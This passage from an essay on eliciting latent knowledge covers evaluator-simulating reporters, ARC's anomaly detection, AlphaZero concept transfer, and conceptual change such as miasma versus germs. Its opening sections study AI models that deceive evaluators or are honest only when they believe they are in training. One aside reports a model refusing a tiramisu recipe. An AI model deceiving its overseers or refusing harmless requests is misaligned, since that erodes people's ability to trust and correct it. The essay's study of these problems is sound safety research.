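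With perfect labels, the agent may still be honest, but the theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed. Friedl and colleagues also show that, for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. Accurate feedback therefore makes honesty an optimal strategy, but not the only one.

The proofs set ontology mismatch aside, so the difficulty would remain even if someone had solved the translation problem. It arises because the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training. If she were right everywhere, predicting her verdicts and telling the truth would give the same answers. Demski's ideal reasoner might be close to such an evaluator, but no such reasoner is available in practice.

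The method of Harris and colleagues, which describes the evaluator to the model, may get around this if the model can learn from flawed evaluators how to satisfy a better one. Their addition test is a fairly easy version of the task. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a user's wrong sum and s points for accepting it, where s measured how easily the evaluator was swayed and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. After training, the model was given a description corresponding to an s of zero. Accuracy averaged 73.8 percent, against 51.5 percent without descriptions and 48.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards. But rejecting the wrong sum had already earned more points in training whenever s was below 1, so the model had met evaluators who favored the right answer and only had to continue the pattern.

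Their other experiment is closer to what ELK would need, because no good evaluator appeared in training. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on political writing with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. They then asked the model for "unbiased" writing, a label it had not seen in this training. On 1,350 new pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue, an automated judge rated 64.8 percent of the results even-handed. The figure was 49.8 percent without the labels and 49.4 percent with shuffled labels.

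The original model, before any of this training, had scored 82.0 percent, so the labels reversed a little less than half of the drop caused by the slanted data. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training texts, and Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as evidence only of the direction of the effect. More importantly for ELK, the model already had a good idea of what "unbiased" meant. Nobody knows whether a model would have an equally usable idea of a person who has studied its whole computation without limit.

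ARC has since focused on explaining predictions. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, uses the vault example again to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will "actually" stay there from a prediction that it will only appear to stay. It proposes finding out why the predictor predicts a visible diamond in ordinary runs, and raising an alarm when it predicts one for a different reason.

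If "knows" has no meaning beyond this standard, the method is impossible to refute. A counterexample would need a predictor that knew the diamond was gone while the ordinary explanation still accounted for its prediction, and a defender could always say that the predictor didn't know. But people can test the method on thefts where, by ARC's informal criteria, nobody would doubt what the predictor knew.

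Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, describes its current plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to use predictions from mechanistic explanations to define a better training objective. For instance, an explanation of why a model's answers are accurate might show that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan does not use a reporter or an idealized learner.

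The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 percent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

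## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from it that seemed to be missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest players. This is probably the closest anyone has come to creating a real idealized learner, but the players had limited time and studied only a small part of the model, and it is hard to say how much they learned.

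### Finding concepts without names

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that uses the network to play out possible continuations. For any position, the search selects one line of play and rates others lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept behind such a preference would correspond to a direction in the network's internal activity. They represented this direction as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each unit in a layer of the network.

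Let z⁺ₜ be the layer's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same point in a rejected line. The method looks for a v that satisfies

   v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

while keeping the numbers in v small overall, which makes most of them zero. Suppose a layer had only three units, with activity (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. Then v = (0, 1, 0) would satisfy the condition, because 5 is more than 3. Each of the two layers they searched had 16,384 units, and each v had to satisfy the condition for several rejected lines at once. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that explain what a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

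This procedure needs no human labels, but it produces many candidates that are familiar ideas or that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teaching test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

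They then checked each remaining concept for novelty. They tried to reconstruct v from the patterns of activity that human grandmasters' games produce in AlphaZero's network, and again from the patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

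A concept that passes the novelty test fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a human player could still have had the idea. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defenses around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would have had a losing position. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way the plan combined such ideas surprised the grandmaster. The concepts in this study may therefore be much less alien than those ARC worries about.

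Other evidence suggests that strong chess models move away from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. Human concepts are therefore harder to detect in the deeper layers, but we can't tell from this what replaces them.

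### Four players and thirteen concepts

All four grandmasters had held a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two received the same set. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

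| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but results from the same player are not independent, and there were only four players. The player who started lowest gained the most and the one who started highest gained the least, a pattern that luck tends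 to produce. Luck less easily explains why all four improved.

Even a real improvement might not come from learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player may start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and think it is less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas, but they can't say how large the effect was. They add that differences in puzzle difficulty, or overthinking by the players, may also have affected the scores.

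The study would have been stronger with a control group of other grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues used this kind of control to check that the AI students had learned something specific. They call their result with people a proof of concept. It is reasonable evidence that top players can improve at puzzles like these by studying AlphaZero's play, but much weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the vectors represent.

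### How to tell whether someone has learned a concept

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a criterion in 1988 that includes the missing comparison. He called machine learning weak if a program's predictions improve with more data, strong if the program also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read, and ultra-strong if it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who studied only the same data.

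Much work has aimed at the middle level. Meta-DENDRAL, an early Stanford program that King (2026) discusses in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, used examples to learn rules for interpreting chemical measurements. Chemists could read such rules, but that doesn't show that reading them would improve chemists' work.

The ultra-strong criterion would rule out improvement from practice alone, but it still measures people's performance, which can improve for many reasons. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest a more specific test. They want language models to teach people in conversation while keeping track of what each person already understands. After the lesson, the person predicts whether the concept applies to a new case, and the tester compares this prediction with the model's verdict. For example, if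 a model has taught someone that it gives high ratings to flowery answers, that person should be able to predict which new answers it will rate highly. When the model's verdict is unavailable, Kim and colleagues would measure performance instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

This test would have been possible with AlphaZero, since a computer can check whether the lines of play from a new position satisfy the inequalities that define v. Schut and colleagues instead asked the grandmasters for moves, so a player could have improved without noticing that the four puzzles for a concept had anything in common. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be obvious what two of their examples share.

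Suppose a player judged whether each of 20 new positions had the concept, and half of them did. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time, so a high score would show that the player had learned something. But that could be a different concept that gives the same answers on those 20 positions.

People also need some way to find out when they are wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed 74 studies of people working with AI advice and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical study gave people 30 trials and no practice. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standardized units. With both explanations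 and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the plausible range for this gain included zero.

These comparisons are between studies, none of which had varied the feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference. They also measure joint performance rather than what people learned from the collaboration. Still, they give some reason to doubt that an explanation teaches much to people who can't check it. In the chess study, the players could check their own ideas against AlphaZero's continuations.

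### The same answers with a different meaning

Tests on new cases work only if the cases separate the right concept from the alternatives. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) built a small world where they could measure this exactly. The title refers to a story, probably invented, in which explorers on James Cook's expedition ask an animal's name and write down the reply without knowing what question the speaker thought they had asked.

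Their world has 32 scenes, which differ in shape (triangle or circle), color (red or blue), motion (fast or still) and number (one to four). A speaker describes the scenes in an invented language that groups them in unfamiliar ways. The language has no word for any shape, and "zumu" means "red and fast". A computer program tries to work out what each word means by showing the speaker scenes and recording which words the speaker uses.

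For one experiment, Cordella and Cappelli chose the scenes so that "red and triangular" fit the evidence for "zumu" as well as the true meaning did. The two meanings give the same answer in 24 of the 32 scenes, and differ only for red things that are either fast circles or still triangles. One learner saw only random scenes from the 24 and matched "zumu" to the single attribute that most often went with it, which was wrong in all 50 runs. A more careful learner considered every possible meaning and correctly eliminated those that conflicted with the evidence. Both meanings remained, and it settled on "red and triangular" in all 50 runs.

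A third learner chose its own scenes, looking for ones on which the remaining meanings disagreed. It recorded a prediction before asking the speaker. It eliminated "red and triangular" in all 50 runs, after about 41 exchanges on average. It found the true meaning in 28 runs and left the word unresolved in the other 22. When Cordella and Cappelli removed the eight scenes that could distinguish the two candidate meanings, it never settled on the wrong one. It reported both candidates in nine runs and gave no answer in the other 41.

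This is a very small world, with far simpler hypotheses and a far simpler learner than when a person studies a neural network. When the speaker chose the wrong word 10 percent of the time, the method left most words unresolved and occasionally accepted a false meaning. But even a perfect learner would not have been helped by more agreement on uninformative cases. Cordella and Cappelli point out that a reporter in ELK could go wrong in the same way.

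The same could easily happen to a grandmaster. Suppose a player concludes from AlphaZero's solutions that one should prepare slowly before attacking, while the network's concept applies only when the opponent's pieces can't easily regroup. The two ideas might lead to the same move in all four test puzzles. To tell them apart, someone would have to know what the player had concluded and then find positions where the two ideas lead to different moves. It therefore helps if the player can put the idea into words, although players often can't fully explain their judgment.

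### Words for machine concepts

Chess players share words such as "fork" and "pin", but they have no word for the plan behind the bishop's detour. Schut and colleagues taught by example partly to avoid needing one. They think any description in ordinary language makes a concept resemble existing ones, so a truly new concept may need a new term.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent such terms deliberately, partly because familiar labels mislead. For example, researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit represents what people mean by sentiment, while an unfamiliar name would remind everyone that it might not. A word has to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth reusing.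 People can also combine it with other words, as they combine "house" with "boat".

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe any new concept with words they already have. But they argue that the description might be too long for anyone to think or talk with efficiently, just as it would be tedious to define a house every time we mentioned one.

They tried the idea on Gemma, a Google language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary, meant to stand for Gemma's own notion of a good answer, and trained only the word's internal representation, using pairs of answers that Gemma had scored high and low. When a prompt asked for an extremely "good" answer in this new sense, Gemma gave its own answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When the prompt asked for an extremely "not good" one, the scores averaged 3.2. In the second case, Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu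 recipe and mentioned hazardous ingredients.

People can use this word to get answers that Gemma rates highly without knowing which qualities Gemma rates highly. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They count a new word as successful if it helps people communicate something useful, such as a request for answers that are "good" in the machine's sense but short. In this experiment Gemma learned the word, but nobody tested whether a person could learn it. A person who had learned it should at least be able to predict Gemma's scores for new answers.

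### Passing a discovery on

A concept adds little to human knowledge if only one person can use it and it disappears when that person stops playing. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether a strategy found by a machine could survive as people learned it from each other. Their 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves along a network of links, each of which adds or subtracts points. The obvious strategy is to avoid losses and collect 200 points at a time, for a maximum of 2,000. A player who first accepts three losses of 50 points reaches links worth 400 and can earn up to 2,650.

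Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the groups, programs trained on the game took three of the eight places in the first generation. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves on four networks. The players didn't know whether they had chosen a person or a program. Every network was new to the player, so memorizing a route wouldn't help.

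In the groups without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups with programs, 90 percent of the second generation chose to learn from a program. The strategy lasted through every later generation in nine of these 15 groups and died out in the other six. By the last generation, people in these groups were learning only from other people, and they still scored about 229 points more than people in the groups without programs. A group counted as having kept the strategy if its best players did, so many people in such a group may never have learned it.

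Players also wrote down how they approached the game, but the next generation never saw these notes. In the groups that had started with programs, between 30 and 50 percent of each later generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. So a strategy can spread by demonstration even when many people don't describe it, although some of them may have understood it without writing it down.

In pilot studies by Brinkmann and colleagues, people found easy strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn and pass on. The researchers therefore chose a game whose strategy was hard to discover but easy to state, since "take small losses early to reach bigger gains" uses only familiar concepts. The result is encouraging about how far people can spread a machine's discovery, but it provides little evidence about concepts that can't be put in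 familiar terms.

### From better moves to old questions

The chess study and the network game both measure success by a standard that people and programs already share. The rules of chess define winning, so a grandmaster and AlphaZero can choose different moves while pursuing the same goal. ELK, however, requires answers to questions whose terms may have no counterpart in the model. "Is White's king safe?" would be a closer chess equivalent, because players use the idea constantly but the rules don't define it.

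A grandmaster who had learned to find AlphaZero's moves might still be unable to say whether a plan leaves the king safe in the sense players meant before learning its concepts. Schut and colleagues made a start on linking AlphaZero's concepts to ones people had already labeled by computing a graph of connections between them. For instance, the graph connected the concept behind the bishop's detour to White's control of space and to recapturing material. But the players never had to make these connections themselves.

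The chess study shows that experts can learn to play more like AlphaZero on unfamiliar puzzles, but the puzzles did not require them to use its concepts to answer a question people were already asking. To test whether players can do this, as the endorsement standard requires, an experimenter could ask them about king safety before and after the lessons, and have them explain any changed answer by pointing to something in AlphaZero's analysis. The experimenter would also need to check that players still meant the same thing by "safe" afterwards.

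## Miasma and germs: does the learner still answer the original question?

A grandmaster who has studied AlphaZero may come to mean something new by "safe" without noticing. Whole sciences have changed the meanings of their words in this way. Before germ theory, many physicians blamed epidemics on miasma, a poisonous air thought to rise from rotting matter. ARC's 2021 report describes a hypothetical in which people who still believe in miasma question an AI that knows about viruses. When ten guests fall ill after a party, the people ask the AI whether miasma was present.

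Christiano and colleagues think the AI should answer yes. Something real makes guests at the same party fall ill together, people who believe in miasma can often recognize when it has happened, and "miasma" is their only word for it. If a bioterrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the illnesses would form the same pattern, but only because somebody had arranged them, so the AI should answer no.

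In both cases, a person who had fully learned germ theory would most naturally reply that there is no such thing as miasma, which would be the correct answer under the endorsement standard. The table adds a third case, in which a foul smell fills the house and nobody falls ill. ARC does not discuss this case, so its last entry extends ARC's rule.

| What happened | Answer before learning germ theory | Answer after learning it | Answer by ARC's rule |
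|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outbreak of flu | Yes | No, miasma does not exist | Yes |
| Poisoning that looks like an outbreak | Yes, by mistake | No, miasma does not exist | No |
| Foul smell, nobody ill | Probably yes | No, miasma does not exist | Probably no |

The learner and ARC's rule give the same answer about the poisoning only by coincidence. The learner would answer no whatever had happened, so the person who asked would find out nothing about this party. ARC's rule distinguishes the outbreak from the poisoning, which is probably the difference she cares about most.

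Christiano and colleagues would not accept any case about miasma as convincing evidence that a training method fails, because the old theory was too crude to settle many questions clearly. They consider finding the right answer here a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning. But the endorsement standard is a philosophical proposal about what makes answers right, so miasma is a fair test of it.

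### How learning can change a question

People who learn more about a subject can drop a concept, split it in two, or move its boundary. Chemists dropped phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Joseph Priestley used the name "dephlogisticated air" for a gas in which things burned unusually well. Antoine Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen and held that burning things absorb it. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* examines the arguments of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who grants that at first neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better. He thinks weight measurements in the 1780s decided the matter by showing that burning things take something in.

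Suppose one of Priestley's colleagues had asked whether a certain jar contained dephlogisticated air. A modern chemist could say no, because there is no phlogiston to remove from air, or yes, because the jar contains oxygen. Kitcher's solution is that the phrase referred to oxygen on some occasions and to nothing on others, though a critic has argued that nobody can say which occasions are which. Ladyman (2011) concluded in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* that phlogiston theory got some of the world's causal structure right, and that we can regard some of its central terms as referring to real things. This is close to ARC's view of miasma. So even when a science has dropped a concept completely, its old questions may still have useful answers.

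In Newton's physics, a body has one mass, which stays the same at any speed. Relativity split this concept into rest mass, which does not depend on speed, and relativistic mass, which increases with it. If a body with a rest mass of one kilogram moves at 60 percent of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 1 / √(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 kilograms. If a Newtonian asks whether the body still has a mass of one kilogram, the answer is yes for rest mass and no for relativistic mass. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there was no fact about which one Newtonians meant. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as being that their word partially referred to both. Nobody had reason to notice the difference, because at the speed of an airliner the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion.

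In Ptolemy's system, the Sun was a planet and the Earth was not. Copernicus reversed this, which moved the boundary of "planet". If asked whether a planet was above the horizon at noon, an astronomer in Ptolemy's Alexandria could say yes with certainty, because the Sun was. A Copernican would first have to check where Venus, Mars and the others were. Neither would be wrong about the sky. Boundary changes may be the easiest kind of conceptual change to miss, because the old question still makes sense and gets a sensible answer.

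### Learning both vocabularies

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, called theories separated by changes like these "incommensurable", meaning that no common language exists into which we could fully translate both. He did not mean that scientists can't compare such theories or choose between them rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains that his later argument relied on a rule about words for kinds of things. Within one vocabulary, two kinds can't share members unless one includes the other. For example, no dog is a cat, but every dog is a mammal. Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's planets break this rule because both include Mars, but only Ptolemy's include the Sun and only Copernicus's include Earth. In Ptolemy's vocabulary, "planets orbit the Sun" would therefore imply that the Sun orbits itself.

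The standard reply is that scientists can learn both vocabularies, and Kuhn agreed. He had done it himself as a graduate student. Passages of Aristotle's physics seemed absurd to him until he realized that the word translated as "motion" also covered changes such as growth and decay. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn held that with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything that people can say in another. But she does so by learning the other language, and becoming bilingual does not guarantee that she can translate. He had already distinguished interpreting an old theory from translating it in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), and argued that only interpretation is possible.

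An idealized learner could then keep the old concept of miasma alongside the new one of a virus, and use whichever a question called for. Kuhn requires the learner to keep the two vocabularies strictly apart. Whether people can do this is partly a question for psychology.

### Old ideas that survive the lesson

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements about nature as true or false, as fast as they could without giving up accuracy. Childhood intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "Being sneezed on can make a person sick", and disagree on the other half, such as "Being cold can make a person sick", which the researchers scored as false. If science lessons had replaced the childhood intuitions, the two halves should have been about equally easy.

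In Shtulman and Valcarcel's study, students judged statements about germs correctly 90 percent of the time when intuition and science agreed and 69 percent when they conflicted. Their answers took an average of 2.72 and 2.98 seconds, respectively. Answers to conflicting statements were less accurate and slower in all ten subjects, which included astronomy, evolution and fractions, and the delay was reliable in eight. Errors don't explain the delay, because it remained among correct answers alone.

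Their study, published in 2012, tested 150 students and found the same pattern. Bonar, who described the study for the researchers' college, reported that students with more expertise in a subject took longer to judge its conflicting statements than students with less. *Bundles of Contradiction*, by Shtulman and Lombrozo, summarizes later work in which science professors judged such statements more accurately than undergraduates did, but no faster.

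Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to remove the conflict. In one study of 100 students, some saw scientific images such as force diagrams between the statements, and others saw everyday photographs, such as barbells. The scientific images made answers to counterintuitive statements more accurate but not faster. In another study, 138 students took a tutorial that refuted common misconceptions, with the same result. Shtulman and Young conclude that people can learn to put the scientific answer first, but that the old answer still competes with it.

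Slow answers are only indirect evidence that an old concept survives, and Shtulman and Lombrozo accept that conflicts within a single theory might also cause delays. They put more weight on the agreement between different kinds of evidence, such as the finding that adults with Alzheimer's disease go back to explanations that young children give. If they are right, the bilingual learner is realistic, at least for concepts people acquired early. But the same results suggest that learners struggle to keep the vocabularies apart, since old ideas interfere with new ones even in experts.

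People may also keep using an old concept openly. Shtulman and Lombrozo describe a study in South Africa in which adults judged the possible causes of a hypothetical case of AIDS. Most accepted both biological causes, such as unprotected sex, and supernatural ones, such as witchcraft, although they understood well how the disease spreads. Some people combine the two by treating germs as the immediate cause and witchcraft as the more distant one. A person who thinks this way could learn everything about viruses and still answer yes to a question about witchcraft. So the "no" in the table's third column is what we would expect from a typical modern learner, but it doesn't follow from germ theory alone.

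### Concepts that shift with the examples

A learner's concept can also change without any new theory, when only the mix of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed the same did not change their answers.

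The effect still appeared when the researchers announced that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to answer consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common, people's concept of blue narrowed. In a study with 800 computer-generated faces, people counted more faces as threatening once threatening faces had become rare. In another, people judging 240 research proposals rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones after clearly unethical ones had become rare.

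Other research has found the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which tests novices and experts on images of blood cells, notes that people searching for something rare typically become more reluctant to say they have found it. Feedback after each answer can affect which way their judgments shift, so we can't predict the direction from rarity alone.

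An idealized learner would study far more cases than the person who asked the question, and in different proportions. Suppose the learner worked through millions of nights in the vault, almost all without a theft. By the end, a guard who moved the diamond to clean the pedestal might look like a thief to the learner. The learner wouldn't have acquired a new theory of theft, and might be sure of having used the word the same way throughout. Fortunately, the shift in the dot experiments was mostly in the middle of the color range, and the students kept calling the bluest dots blue.

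People may also revise their standards on purpose. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check the output of language models. A model suggests criteria for a good answer, the developer grades some answers as good or bad, and the tool selects automatic checks that agree with those grades. Nine professionals who use language models at work tried it. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but they also learned what their criteria were by grading. Even people who began by grading later refined their criteria, and some changed earlier grades.

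Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and found that some criteria seemed to depend on the particular answers a person had seen. The study was small and involved a single task, so it can't show how common the problem is. Unlike the dots, it raises the question of whether a grader who changes an old grade has discovered what she wanted all along, which fits the evidential reading, or has started to want something else. Her corrected grades look the same either way, and she may not know which happened.

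### Asking the learner what the asker meant

The obvious way to repair the endorsement standard is to ask the bilingual learner, who knows both theories, what the original asker meant by "miasma" and whether anything at the party fitted that meaning. This would replace the question of whether miasma was present. The learner could then answer yes for the outbreak and no for the poisoning, as ARC wants.

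The learner has to combine the asker's concepts with facts she lacks. A learner who also adopted her evidence would repeat her mistaken yes about the poisoning, just as the human simulator would. So the learner must imagine what the asker would say if she knew what had happened. This is easy for the poisoning, because she already knows what poison is. But telling her about viruses would mean teaching her germ theory, and she might then say that miasma doesn't exist.

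One way around this is to imagine telling her only what she can understand without changing her concepts. She would hear about the poisoner but not the virus, and her answers would match ARC's. This would work as long as people could describe the important facts at least roughly in her vocabulary. For example, it would be enough to tell her that somebody made them ill on purpose, even if the weapon were a virus she could not conceive of.

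A harder problem is that her word combined several beliefs. She thought that miasma smelled foul, came from rotting matter and made people ill together. Flu at a clean, fresh-smelling house fits only the last, so the learner has to decide which belief matters most. Following ARC's rule in effect means choosing the last. Kuhn compares such decisions to translating literature, where a translator must choose which aspects of a sentence to preserve. He thinks there is "no such thing as being merely right or wrong" in these decisions, so two honest and equally well-informed learners could give different answers.

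The choice can matter in practice. Suppose the illness were cholera, which spreads mainly through contaminated water. By ARC's rule, the answer to "Was there miasma?" would probably still be yes, since something in the place was making people ill together. A person who believed in bad air would open the windows and keep drinking from the same well. The answer would fit her use of the word, but it would confirm the belief that put her in danger. A plain no might make her think the place was safe. The learner could avoid both mistakes by explaining that the water was contaminated, but that would no longer answer her question.

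### Asking the earlier self to approve

The asker could instead approve a translation before anybody starts learning. The learner might propose that "miasma" mean whatever in a place passes illness from one person to another, and use that meaning only if she agreed. Her approval would give the translation an authority that a learner's guess about her meaning lacks.

But the learner's earlier self can only approve a translation she understands. In Kuhn's view, some statements of a new theory can't be made in the old vocabulary. A follower of Ptolemy, for example, could not have made sense of "planets orbit the sun". If the proposed translation mentions viruses, she has to learn about them before she can judge it, and then she is no longer the earlier self whose approval was supposed to count. If it doesn't mention them, it may be too vague to settle new cases.

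She may also approve or refuse for bad reasons. A believer in miasma might insist that the smell is essential, and a translation that respected her wishes would then answer no for most outbreaks of flu. The results of Shankar and colleagues suggest that people discover some of their criteria only when they see actual cases. A translation she approved in advance would leave those criteria out, so she might reject its results when she saw them.

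Developers could still use the learner's earlier answers to test whether she has kept the old concept. Before the lessons, they could record her answers to a hundred cases. After the lessons, they could ask her to predict those answers. If she did badly, she would have lost the old concept or never understood it. A good score would show that she had kept it, but the test would cover only cases she could judge before the lessons, and the endorsement standard matters most for the cases she couldn't. Developers could extend the test by showing her harder cases a few at a time before the lessons, though the order might then affect the result.

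### Asking about causes

The remaining fix is to ask only questions whose answers would stay the same however much someone learned, as narrow elicitation does, and to leave other questions for later. A believer in miasma and a virologist should give the same answer to "Did ten guests fall ill?"

It is also hard to know beforehand which questions will keep their meaning when our concepts change. An astronomer in Ptolemy's time would have seen nothing unclear about whether the Sun was a planet, but Copernicus's theory changed what counted as one. Some concepts we are equally certain about may change too. ARC partly avoids this problem by changing what people ask. When it is unclear whether something falls under a concept, people can ask how it came to look as if it does.

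In the example of the AI that has no notion of a lasting chair, Christiano and colleagues do not much care whether the chair in the room now counts as the one that was there a minute ago. They care about why it looks the same. Nothing may have happened to it, or someone may have replaced it with a good copy. If someone swapped the chair using principles that no human understands, the AI doesn't have to explain them, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

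Gradual replacement works the same way. Philosophers have long argued about whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after people have replaced all its planks. Christiano and colleagues leave that question open. But the ship still looks as it did for a definite reason, which is that people tend to replace planks with similar ones. Learning a new theory of identity might change a person's mind about whether it is the same ship, but it would give her no reason to doubt this account of how the planks got there.

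Learning more physics won't settle whether something an AI built atom by atom counts as a strawberry, so people may have to ask instead where the thing on the plate came from. If someone picked it from a strawberry plant, the person asking can understand that explanation. If the AI assembled it, the best available answer may be that something happened that she can't understand, but that is enough to tell her it wasn't picked from a plant.

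The AI might have built the plant too, so the next question is where the plant came from. An ordinary plant grew from the seed of an earlier plant. If people keep asking where each plant came from, they eventually reach one that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant. Christiano and colleagues hope to check in a similar way that human reflection has gone well.

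The same approach removes most of the disagreement about the party. Instead of asking about miasma, people could ask whether the guests fell ill the way guests usually fall ill together, or because somebody arranged it. A believer in miasma who knew about the poisoner would give the same answers as a virologist, and so would an AI that followed ARC's rule, without any of them having to decide what "miasma" means.

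Questions about causes still depend on concepts, especially on what counts as the usual way for something to happen. To a believer in miasma, flu and cholera might both be ordinary results of bad air, while a virologist would see two very different processes. If a guest brought a spoiled dish, the case would be harder to classify, since nobody meant harm but the illness didn't pass from guest to guest. Tracing a cause back works best for things with an ordinary history. A new drug designed by an AI has no parent plant, so asking where it came from can't settle whether it is safe.

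Asking about causes also leaves out much of what people want to know. The asker could learn that nobody had poisoned the guests, but to learn how to prevent the next outbreak she would need at least part of germ theory.

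## Is a whale a fish? Whether experts or ordinary speakers settle a concept

A believer in miasma and a virologist use different words because they are separated by a century of science. People in the same city at the same time can also disagree about what a word covers, and then somebody has to decide whose usage counts. In December 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether a whale was a fish.

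### The whale trial

A recent state law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in New York, to protect the public from contaminated oil. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, anyone who avoided inspection owed $25 a barrel. Samuel Judd, an oil merchant, had three barrels of spermaceti, a waxy substance from the heads of sperm whales. He turned away the inspector, James Maurice, saying that whales were not fish, so whale oil was not fish oil. Maurice sued him for the penalty.

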